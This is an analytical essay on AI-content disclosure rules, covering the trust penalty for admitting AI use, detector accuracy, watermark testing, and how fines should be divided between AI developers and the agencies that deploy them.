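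The difference is greatest for text, where the EU's exemption depends on human review and editorial responsibility. The finished text contains no trace of either. A developer cannot tell whether an editor checked the facts after copying an article out of a chatbot, while the publisher can easily record the reviewer's name and the corrections.

A business that buys a finished film may know no more than the developer, but its contract can require whoever made the film to disclose AI use.

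### The cost of admitting AI use

Many deployers that know they should label their content also have a reason not to, because disclosure can reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma*, by Schilke and Reimann, reports 13 experiments comparing people and organisations that disclosed AI use with others that did not. More than 5,000 people took part, according to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed AI use, and investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed it.

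Trust fell even when the disclosure explained that a human had reviewed the output or that AI had only done the proofreading. It also fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so making disclosure a legal duty does not prevent the loss of trust. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and considered AI accurate.

Trust dropped further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. Long's *The Disclosure Dilemma* similarly found that later exposure seriously damaged trust in the source of public-health messages, but also that readers did not suspect AI when the messages were of professional quality. An agency that expects nobody to find out can therefore decide that silence is safer.

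Schilke and Reimann confirmed the effect in a 2026 follow-up. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they attribute it to people seeing AI-assisted work as less typical, less committed and less authentic, and warn that it can "incentivize concealment". No one appears to have published a failed direct replication of the 2025 experiments, but a successful replication by the same two researchers is weaker support than one by an independent team.

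There is independent evidence for creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, having registered their plans in advance. People rated writing lower if they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it, and none of the remedies tested reliably removed the effect. The effect was small, however. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research, reports an average drop in ratings of 6.2%, with a standardised effect of 0.24. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen rating from the "human" group would be higher than one from the "AI" group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

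Results for news and research are more mixed. In experiments from 2022 with over 4,000 people, an "AI-generated" label reduced trust in news stories by 7 to 14 percentage points, according to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found a decline with detailed disclosures but not with one-line ones. That study had only 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), disclosure increased machine-learning experts' trust in research summaries. Many of the experts favoured disclosure as a professional norm, and without it they focused on looking for signs of AI.

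Advertising is the most relevant field here, but the evidence conflicts. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that a study by Koning and Voorveld found both positive and negative effects of disclosure in advertising. On TikTok, Carney, Riveros and Tully found that AI labels reduced engagement, apparently because users thought the creators had made less effort. Signs of greater effort softened the effect, according to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Advertisers therefore have some reason to fear a label, but cannot assume that they will lose customers.

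People may not disclose AI use for reasons other than fear of losing trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers in which potential reasons for not disclosing included having decided for themselves that the use was appropriate and regarding it as normal. A clearer rule might persuade these people to disclose, but it would do little to deter an agency that hides its use of an AI-generated customer to sell more vacuum cleaners.

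### How often AI content is labelled

AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, looked for AI-generated imagery in the top search results on TikTok and Instagram in 2025. About half of the AI content it found on TikTok had a label. It found only 13 AI posts on Instagram, of which three (23%) had a label. Accounts that specialised in automatically producing and distributing AI content had posted more than 80% of the AI imagery it found on TikTok.

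These figures are a poor guide to how well businesses obey a labelling law, because they date from before the EU duty applied, mix commercial accounts with private ones, and do not show whether the creator or the platform added the label. The true share of AI content that is labelled may also be lower, because researchers can count only the AI content they recognise, and a good unlabelled fake looks like an ordinary video.

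### Testing a generator

A tester can check whether a generator marks its output by making videos with it. The tester then knows that AI made the videos and only has to look for the mark. If the generator leaves the mark off 5% of its videos at random, a tester who makes 100 videos has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The developer or a court's expert can repeat the test and challenge the result.

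Interaction notices are even easier to test. An official can open a shop's chatbot, read the first screen and save a copy.

Watermarks are harder to check because the tester needs software that can read them. *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 does not require a shared test or an independent audit, and that the detection tools may be available only through services the developers control, which would make it difficult to check a developer's assurance that its mark works. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) reads the article more strictly, saying that a provider must be able to demonstrate at an audit that its marks are robust and independently verifiable. The two readings are compatible if a provider has to give this demonstration only when an authority asks for it.

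Outsiders can sometimes test for a watermark without the developer's help. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test of a commercial language model's text watermark using only the access any customer has. The researchers stored the model's answers, so others can recalculate the statistics without running the model again. They caution that an unusual word pattern might come from how the model normally writes rather than from a watermark. An authority would have to rule out that explanation before deciding that a watermark was present.

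### Proving that one item came from AI

The missing label on the vacuum-cleaner testimonial is easy to see, but the authority must also prove that one was required. How hard this is depends largely on the developer, because marking the output makes customers' breaches easier to prove. In case B the generator's mark is still in the file, and a signed record naming the generator is strong evidence against the agency. In case A there is no mark to find. In case C the agency has removed the mark, but part of it may have survived, or the developer may have kept a fingerprint of the original video.

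If content carries no mark, an authority might use a detector, a program that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three text detectors. The test used 495 passages that people wrote before 2022, 297 that AI wrote from a simple instruction, and 297 in which AI imitated a particular author from five samples.

| Detector | Human text flagged as AI | Plain AI text missed | AI imitation missed |
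|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

These results are good, and much better than detectors' reputation would suggest. That reputation comes partly from a 2023 test, recounted in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) also found that Pangram made almost no errors on longer passages and slightly more on short ones. An advertising slogan would be far harder to classify than Epoch AI's passages of about 500 words.

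The detector made no errors on 495 passages, but by a standard statistical rule its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 495). At that rate, a regulator that scanned a million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 6,000 of them.

Detectors do worse when people and AI have both worked on a text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published research abstracts. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013–15. After an AI model had polished the wording of these and more recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero 38–49%. These flags were correct, but the scores could not show whether the ideas were the author's or how much the AI had contributed, and disclosure laws often depend on those distinctions. When Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions through software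 sold for evading detectors, both tools missed more than 96%. Someone who deliberately hides AI use may therefore be less likely to be caught than an honest author who used AI to improve a few sentences is to be flagged.

Human editing can also change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 pairs of documents before and after professional editing. The editing shifted scores enough to matter in practice for 7 of 13 detectors, though the author and content stayed the same.

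Detection results for images and video need similar caution. The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026) reports that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP use visual detection tools but also rely on other evidence because the tools sometimes make mistakes.

### Why a 1% error rate can mislead

Suppose that an authority scans 1,000 advertisements, 100 of which are AI-made. Its detector catches 90% of the AI-made ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

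- Correctly flagged: 90% × 100 = 90.
- Wrongly flagged: 1% × 900 = 9.
- Flagged in total: 90 + 9 = 99.

Nine of the 99 flagged advertisements, or one in 11, were made without AI, and the detector misses ten that were made with it. An official who takes a "1% error rate" to mean that each flag is 99% certain would be wrong about nine times as often as expected.

The result depends heavily on how common AI is among the items scanned:

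| AI-made items per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | About 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 500 | 450 | 5 | 1% |

The same detector's results are therefore much more convincing in a campaign full of generated faces than in a random sample of small-town newspapers. Alexios Mantzarlis, Indicator's co-founder, told the Reuters Institute that Pangram is probably solid for estimating how much AI text a large collection contains, but that he worried about its use in individual cases. He had produced 588 deliberately difficult AI texts to test it, and it classified 86% of them as human.

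Checking a text with a second detector helps less than it seems to, because detectors often wrongly flag the same human writing. If two tools each wrongly flagged 1% of human texts and their errors were independent, both would flag only one human text in 10,000. In the 2023 test, 18 of the 91 essays were wrongly flagged by all seven detectors, compared with about three expected if errors had been independent and occurred at the average rate.

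A correct flag also does not prove a breach, because a detector cannot determine whether disclosure was required. Some of the 90 AI-made advertisements may be obvious cartoons, and an AI-written article may have had the human review that exempts it from the EU's labelling rule.

### Records that can settle the matter

A flag is more useful as a reason to ask questions than as evidence for a fine. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any disclosed AI use and the author's explanation. Mantzarlis suggests comparing a suspicious article with the reporter's earlier work. A publisher that claims the exemption for reviewed text should be able to name the reviewer and produce the corrected draft.

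Filming a real person leaves more records than writing a text. If the woman in the testimonial exists, the agency should have her name, a signed release, the unedited footage and probably an invoice from the camera crew. If she does not, the agency's files may contain the instructions it gave the generator, a subscription payment and messages about how she should look. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets authorities require companies to hand over relevant documents and data, so authorities do not have to rely on what the agency volunteers.

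The generator's developer may hold the best evidence, such as a log linking the agency's account to the video. That evidence is missing if the developer keeps no logs or the agency ran an open model on its own computer. The authority would then depend on the agency's records, which a small agency that expected an investigation could have deleted.

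## How should the penalty be divided?

A good penalty would make hiding AI use unprofitable without punishing companies for things they could not prevent. Lawmakers have four main options. They can punish only the deployer, punish only the developer, punish each company for its own breach, or also make the developer pay when its customers break the rules. The EU AI Act punishes each company for its own breach, and California's separate laws have much the same effect. In the vacuum-cleaner example, the choice of scheme decides who pays:

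| Scheme | Case A: no mark, no label | Case B: mark, no label | Case C: agency removes the mark and adds no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer pays | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Only the developer pays, for missing marks | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| Each pays for its own breach | Developer and agency | Agency | Agency |
| The developer also answers for deployers | Developer and agency | Developer and agency | Developer and agency |

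### How large must the penalty be?

Viewers cannot avoid dishonest advertisers because they do not know which ones are dishonest. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, describes a similar problem with restaurants. Diners may know how common food poisoning is without knowing which kitchens are clean. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene therefore cannot charge more for its meals, so without liability no restaurant has enough reason to spend the money.

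A penalty can supply that reason. A business that cares only about money will disclose its AI use if

chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from hiding.

As an illustration, suppose that an advertising agency gains €2,000 from each advertisement in which it hides an AI-generated customer. The authorities detect 2% of such advertisements, and the agency owns €50,000:

- The penalty needed is €2,000 ÷ 2% = €100,000.
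- The most the agency can pay is €50,000, so its expected loss is 2% × €50,000 = €1,000, half of what it gains.
- If machine-readable marks raise detection to 10%, the penalty needed falls to €2,000 ÷ 10% = €20,000, which the agency can pay.

Raising the fine to €1 million would not help if the chance of detection is 2%, because the agency would still lose only €50,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses "judgment proof" for parties that cannot fully pay what they legally owe. This agency stops being judgment-proof for practical purposes once the chance of detection reaches 4%, which makes its expected loss €2,000 (4% × €50,000).

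Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose distinguishing wrongdoers who escape detection from wrongdoers who cannot pay, two problems that economists have often treated as one. The distinction is useful here because the remedies differ. A higher fine would deter a rich agency that the authorities rarely catch, while a fine of €2,000 would deter a poor agency that they always catch. An agency that is both poor and hard to catch requires better detection or a different sanction.

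Actual maximum fines can also be too low. The AI Act's limit of €60,000 for a small agency with a turnover of €2 million would not deter it at 2% detection. New York's $1,000 for a first violation would be too little even if the state caught every unlabelled advertisement. But an agency can lose more than a fine. If a platform closed the agency's advertising account, costing it €60,000 in future profits, its total loss would be €110,000, which would deter it even at 2% detection.

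The €20,000 penalty also deters less reliably if the agency routinely hides AI use. With 100 such advertisements, it gains €200,000 and can expect ten fines totaling the same amount. If its owners have already withdrawn the profits, the agency can pay only a quarter of that.

Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reports a different starting point for penalties on companies, the harm to society divided by the chance of detection. If one hidden AI customer costs viewers €500 in total and the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty is €500 ÷ 2% = €25,000, which would not stop the agency from hiding its use of AI. Harm is a sensible basis for penalties on useful activities that sometimes cause accidents, such as driving, but it is less suitable for deliberate concealment, which has no comparable benefit worth preserving. A penalty based on harm makes more sense for an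 agency that forgot a label, because there may be no gain to remove.

### Punish the deployer, who chose to conceal

The agency knows that the woman in its testimonial does not exist, and it can add a caption in minutes. This makes it the "least-cost avoider," the party that could have prevented the harm from the missing label with the least effort or expense.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea, and Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) apply it to strict liability in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article. Under the usual carelessness test, a court compares the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm. Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court decide only which party was best placed to make that comparison and act on it. That party would then bear the loss, which would give it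 a reason to find the right precaution.

Calabresi also suggested identifying the party by imagining that the cost of the harm initially falls on somebody at random, and asking whom that person would find it most worthwhile to pay to behave differently. If the developer had to bear the cost of unlabelled testimonials, it would do better to pay the agency to add a caption than to build software that judged the purpose of every clip.

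There is a further argument for concentrating on deployers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation because people use the same model for children's stories, legal drafting and computer code. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the size of the model, which do little to indicate the harm each use could cause. The paper therefore recommends rules about uses and their effects. A visible label fits this approach well, since the need for one depends on how the deployer uses the content.

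The developer, rather than the agency, is the least-cost avoider of a missing mark. Wang and colleagues also recommend that regulators look beyond the final user to the whole chain of events and companies that leads to a harm, and strengthen whatever can interrupt it.

Punishing only the deployer also fails when the deployer is hard to catch and has little money. If developers have no duty to mark AI output, the detection rate in the example may stay at 2%, and the agency will keep hiding its AI customers.

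Lawmakers could require agencies to hold a minimum amount of assets or carry liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such requirements can improve incentives but can also keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance strengthens the incentive to be careful if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, but weakens it otherwise. An insurer could check an agency's published videos for labels, but would struggle to discover which unlabelled ones contained AI-generated material. A €100,000 asset requirement would exclude a freelancer who labelled everything but had only €10,000.

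Personal penalties for the people in charge seem better suited to the problem. Kraakman explains that managers' personal liability can protect victims against companies with too little capital. If the agency's director ordered the concealment and owns a house worth €300,000, a €100,000 penalty is a real threat. Unlike an asset requirement, personal liability costs honest agencies nothing. But the authority would have to prove that the director took part in the decision, or it might punish a manager whom an employee had deceived.

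### Punish the developer, who can build disclosure in for everyone

A developer can mark millions of files with one engineering decision, while a regulator would have to persuade each agency separately to label its videos. Developers are also fewer than deployers, easier to test and often richer. Penalizing them could therefore achieve a lot with few investigations, provided the penalty costs more than compliance.

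As an illustration, suppose that marking costs a large developer 3 million a year. Treating a dollar and a euro as equal, two penalties compare with that cost as follows:

| Penalty | Expected cost per year | Cheaper choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 for each day without marks, with certain detection | 365 × 5,000 = 1.825 million | Pay the penalty |
| A 5% chance of a 300 million fine | 5% × 300 million = 15 million | Add the marks |

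The daily penalty is California's, and the 300 million fine is the AI Act's maximum for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion. The cost of marking and the 5% chance are assumptions. On these figures, the daily penalty would have to rise to about 8,220 before marking became the cheaper choice. The 300 million fine would deter the developer even if the chance of having to pay it were only 1%.

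If courts counted a missing verification tool as a separate violation, the developer's penalty would double to 3.65 million a year. That exceeds the cost of marking, though to comply the developer would also have to pay for the tool.

A large maximum fine deters some developers more than others. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €400 million that is not an SME faces a maximum fine of €15 million. A 5% chance of that fine costs it €750,000 on average. If marking cost it €3 million, the chance of detection would have to reach 20% for the expected fine to match that cost. A smaller developer would probably spend less on marking because it generates fewer files, but some engineering costs do not shrink with the number of customers.

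Punishing only the developer works badly for visible labels. A developer that had to pay for every unlabelled deepfake would probably label everything, so viewers might stop noticing the labels. A deployer could also crop the label out without paying a penalty.

This scheme could also waste money even when it worked. Calabresi and Hirschoff describe a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If the law leaves the loss with a victim who failed to prevent it, the injurer may do nothing and rely on the victim to spend the $50, which is $45 more than necessary. Similarly, if an agency could caption a video for €5 and a developer would have to spend €50 to check whether the video needed a caption, punishing only the developer would waste €45 per video.

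Developers of downloadable models are even less suitable to penalize, though a penalty might lead them to build a watermark into the model before release, if that is technically feasible.

### Punish each company for its own breach

Separate penalties let the law assign each disclosure to the company that can provide it most cheaply. The two penalties also reinforce each other. In the agency example, marks raised detection from 2% to 10% and reduced the necessary penalty from €100,000 to €20,000. Punishing developers for missing marks therefore makes it possible to deter deployers who could not pay a larger fine. The penalty for removing a mark is particularly important because an agency that strips the mark might bring detection back down to 2%, and the €20,000 penalty would then average only €400.

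This scheme works less well when a developer complies but profits from customers who do not. Shavell analyses a similar gap in accident law. Under a negligence rule, drivers have a reason to take care because careful drivers aren't liable. But careful drivers still have some accidents, and because they aren't liable for them, they have no reason to make fewer trips. Pedestrians bear the losses from these accidents, so they have reason both to be careful and to walk less.

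A developer that marks every file is much like the careful driver. It pays no penalty however many unlabelled testimonials its customers publish, and it may even advertise to people who want fake customers. The parallel is imperfect because Shavell's parties are an injurer and a victim, while the developer and the agency both contribute to somebody else's loss. Still, the developer's freedom from penalty is the main reason to consider making developers liable for their customers' failures to disclose as well.

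Separate duties can also leave gaps between companies. Reed and colleagues note that companies in an AI supply chain often keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A developer might know that a popular editing program strips the developer's metadata, while the agency using the program does not. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the problem. In this example, the developer should at least warn its customers, and an agency that ignored the warning would deserve a larger penalty than one that never received it.

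When one omission breaches two duties, as with the voice bot's missing sentence, the authority could reduce one of the fines and still keep the duties separate.

### Make the developer answer for deployers' breaches as well

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should impose liability on gatekeepers, who neither commit the misconduct nor mainly benefit from it but might be able to prevent it. For example, accountants can sometimes stop their clients' frauds, and employers can refuse to hire people who have no right to work. A developer is a gatekeeper if it can refuse to serve an agency that publishes unlabelled fakes.

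The economic case for making developers pay resembles the one for making employers pay for their employees' wrongs. Kraakman explains that this liability is most useful when the wrongdoer cannot pay and the other party can both pay and monitor or control the wrongdoer. A developer with €1 billion can pay the €100,000 that the agency cannot. The developer may also have logs showing that one customer generated hundreds of fictitious satisfied buyers in a week.

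Even a developer that could not stop its customers from hiding their AI use would have to raise its prices to cover the expected penalties. If 10,000 customers caused €1 million in penalties a year, the developer might add €100 a year to each subscription. Shavell's theory supports this because the price would then reflect the harm and people would use the service less. But honest customers would pay as much extra as dishonest ones, unless the developer could tell them apart.

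Wrongdoers can also go elsewhere. According to Kraakman, whether gatekeepers can stop intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid the honest ones. If nine out of ten developers of video generators close the agency's account, the agency can use the tenth or download an open model. Refusing service is more effective against customers who depend on one developer's unusually good product.

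Strict liability for customers' breaches could even discourage a developer from looking for them. The law professor Jennifer Arlen identified this effect in companies that are liable for their employees' crimes, as Kraakman recounts. Monitoring deters some misconduct, but it also creates evidence of the misconduct that remains. Suppose, as an illustration, that the developer owes €2,000 for each unlabelled advertisement that the authorities trace to its generator:

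- Without monitoring, customers publish 1,000 such advertisements and the authorities trace 2%, so the developer pays 20 × €2,000 = €40,000.
- With monitoring, the number falls to 500, but the developer's records help the authorities trace 20%, so it pays 100 × €2,000 = €200,000.

Monitoring halves the number of breaches but multiplies the developer's penalty by five, which discourages developers from monitoring. A knowledge requirement has a similar defect, since it rewards a developer for keeping no records.

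Kraakman describes mixed rules that could reduce this problem. The law can protect a company from extra liability for violations it finds through its own checks, while punishing it for failing to make reasonable checks. It could require developers of AI generators to keep logs, accept complaints and act on clear evidence within a fixed time. A developer would be punished for ignoring such evidence, but not for a breach that it discovered, reported and stopped.

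*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) is sceptical of adding gatekeepers to existing rules. It argues that their liability is justified only if, together with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing at a lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to establish. In disclosure law, liability meets that test more easily for a developer that ignores repeated complaints about one account than for a developer that has never heard of the agency. The first developer could close the account at almost no cost, while the second would have to inspect thousands of customers to find one dishonest one.

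### Why companies share damages but need not share fines

Total damages normally can't exceed the victim's loss. If the seller, the agency and the developer each paid the buyer of the vacuum cleaner her full €200, she would receive €600. The companies therefore have to divide the €200 between them, or one of them has to pay it all.

This limit weakens incentives when more than one party could prevent a loss. Shavell writes that injurers and victims "cannot each bear all accident losses", although each would need to do so to choose the right level of activity. The same problem arises when two companies share damages. Suppose the developer could spend €150 to prevent a loss of €200 that is otherwise certain. If it expects to pay only half the damages, preventing the loss saves it only €100, so it does not spend the €150.

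Shavell adds that a tax on the injurer's activity could solve the problem in his model, because it would give the injurer a reason to act without taking anything from the victim. A fine can work similarly. If the developer expected a €100 fine on top of its €100 share of the damages, spending €150 on prevention would be worthwhile. The state would keep the fine, and the buyer would still receive no more than she lost. Each company's penalty can therefore be large enough to influence its conduct, whatever the other pays. Two large fines can still be excessive if they make companies spend more on prevention than the harm justifies.

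The difference also matters when one company is bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues report that in *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeal court divided a bankrupt party's share of the damages between two others in proportion to their fault. Their shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. If the same method applied to a buyer's $200 loss, with the developer 10% at fault, the seller 40% and a bankrupt agency 50%, the developer would pay $40 and the seller $160. A fine doesn't need to be reallocated in this way, because if the agency cannot pay it, the state receives less but no victim loses compensation.

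### How contracts can move the cost

The company that the law penalises may not be the one that ends up paying. A developer can require an indemnity from its customers, which is a promise to cover any fine they cause, and an agency can ask the developer for the same promise. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a developer and the company offering a product based on its model are usually both corporations, which can negotiate their shares before any harm occurs or when they settle a dispute.

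Kraakman asks why it should matter how the law divides the penalty if the parties can rearrange the division. It may matter little when both can pay and can negotiate easily. Suppose the law fines the developer €20,000 for the agency's missing label, and their contract requires the agency to reimburse the developer. The agency has €50,000, so it can do so, and it pays the same amount as if the authority had fined it directly.

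If the fine is €300,000, the developer can recover at most €50,000 and must bear the other €250,000. It then has a strong reason to check the agency before giving it an account, or to demand a deposit. These precautions could prevent breaches but also exclude small businesses that have done nothing wrong.

Indemnities can also defeat the purpose of a penalty. If a developer promised to reimburse its customers' fines for missing labels, a dishonest agency would keep its €2,000 gain and lose nothing when caught. The law could make such promises unenforceable when the concealment was deliberate. It should still let an agency recover its losses if, for example, the developer's label button failed without warning, because that moves the cost to the company that could have prevented the breach.

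Even without an indemnity, a seller may be able to avoid the cost of a penalty by ordering its advertisements from an agency with few assets. Large companies sometimes leave risky production to small suppliers for this reason. If a seller earns €1 million from fake testimonials, a fine on an agency that owns €50,000 would do little to deter it. Punishing the seller when it ordered the concealment or ignored obvious signs of it would make this arrangement less attractive.

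### Knowledge, intent and the nearest human

The cheapest way to prevent a breach is not always fair. Fining a rich developer every time a customer omits a label might be efficient, even if the developer took all reasonable precautions, but most people would think it less fair than fining an agency that deliberately invented a customer.

A fair division must consider both knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that coherent accountability requires a party to have both at the same time. The agency in case C has both, since it knows the woman is artificial and chooses to remove the mark. A developer that releases an open model may know that somebody will misuse it, but cannot control who. An employee may control an export without knowing that the software drops the metadata.

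Intent should also affect the size of the penalty. An agency that forgets a label and corrects it within an hour has broken the same rule as one that plans to deceive viewers, but it deserves a smaller fine. A strict duty can allow for this difference if the authority sets the fine according to fault. This is fairer than a fixed penalty and simpler than requiring proof of intent before imposing any penalty.

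Too much blame could also fall on whoever touched the content last. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in 2019, comparing that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Nguyen and colleagues define the term as excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. A junior editor could be in this position if the agency set an impossible deadline, the generator's label failed to export and the agency then blamed the editor for publishing the video.

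Fining the agency instead of the editor reduces the risk, but a small agency can still take the blame for a larger company's faulty tool. Elish's warning does not apply to every deployer, though. An agency that chose to present a generated woman as a real customer planned the deception and had full control over the label, so it was not merely the party closest to a machine that failed.

### How mock jurors divided the blame

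In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on how people assign fault when generative AI contributes to harm. They recruited 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. They call the company that offers the AI system the "deployer" and the person who prompts it the "user". In the vacuum-cleaner example, the video generator's developer would be their "deployer" and the agency their "user". "AI company" and "prompter" are clearer names for these roles.

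The experiment used four scenarios: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. Each participant judged two of them. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI company, the prompter and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

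Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both scenarios, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed it much more often for the leaked manuscript (40% of responses) and the deleted files (37%) than for the fake kidnapping (16%) or the weight-loss plan (10%). The fake kidnapping is closest to hidden AI use, because a synthetic voice deceived someone. People may therefore blame the AI less often for a fake testimonial than the overall figure suggests.

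Participants often did not transfer the AI's share of the fault entirely to the company behind it. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI (73%), some of it moved to the victim, the prompter or both:

| Whose share increased | Responses |
|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 |
| Prompter only | 31 |
| Both | 17 |

Part of this increase is arithmetic, because removing the AI's share raises the other three even if a participant keeps them in the same proportions. After allowing for this, 26 of 95 responses (27%) still showed a shift towards the victim or prompter.

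One participant initially gave the victim 10% of the fault, the AI company 40%, the prompter 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI excluded, the participant gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the prompter 45%. The company's share fell even though it had supplied the AI that the participant had blamed. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

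Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when several parties cause a single loss by carelessly offering or using generative AI. This would help when blame shifts to a prompter who cannot pay, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as it did in 24% of the responses that had blamed the AI.

One objection is that jurors might invent a small amount of fault to make a rich company pay. The last part of the experiment tested this by explaining such rules to some participants and showing them how each division of fault would affect the money. Only 10 of 258 responses (4%) then crossed a threshold that changed who owed what, compared with 3 of 131 (2%) in the group that was not told about the thresholds. This is reassuring, but no real money was at stake and the participants did not deliberate as a jury would.

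The participants also usually assigned at least as much fault to a party that had more of an obligation or ability to prevent the harm. This held in 84% of the comparisons, against 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. The pattern suits disclosure law because a developer that omits a required mark has much more obligation and ability to prevent the harm than one that adds the mark and then loses track of the video.

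The scenarios concerned unintentional harm, so they cannot show how much more people would blame an agency that hid AI use on purpose. People may also separate blame from payment. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Gabriel Lima and colleagues found in 2023 that respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Developers' wealth might explain this, although earlier research by Valerie Hans found little support for the idea that jurors simply make rich companies pay. The jurors she studied expected a higher standard of conduct from corporations than from individuals. Many deployers are corporations too, so this gives an advertising agency little reason to expect leniency.
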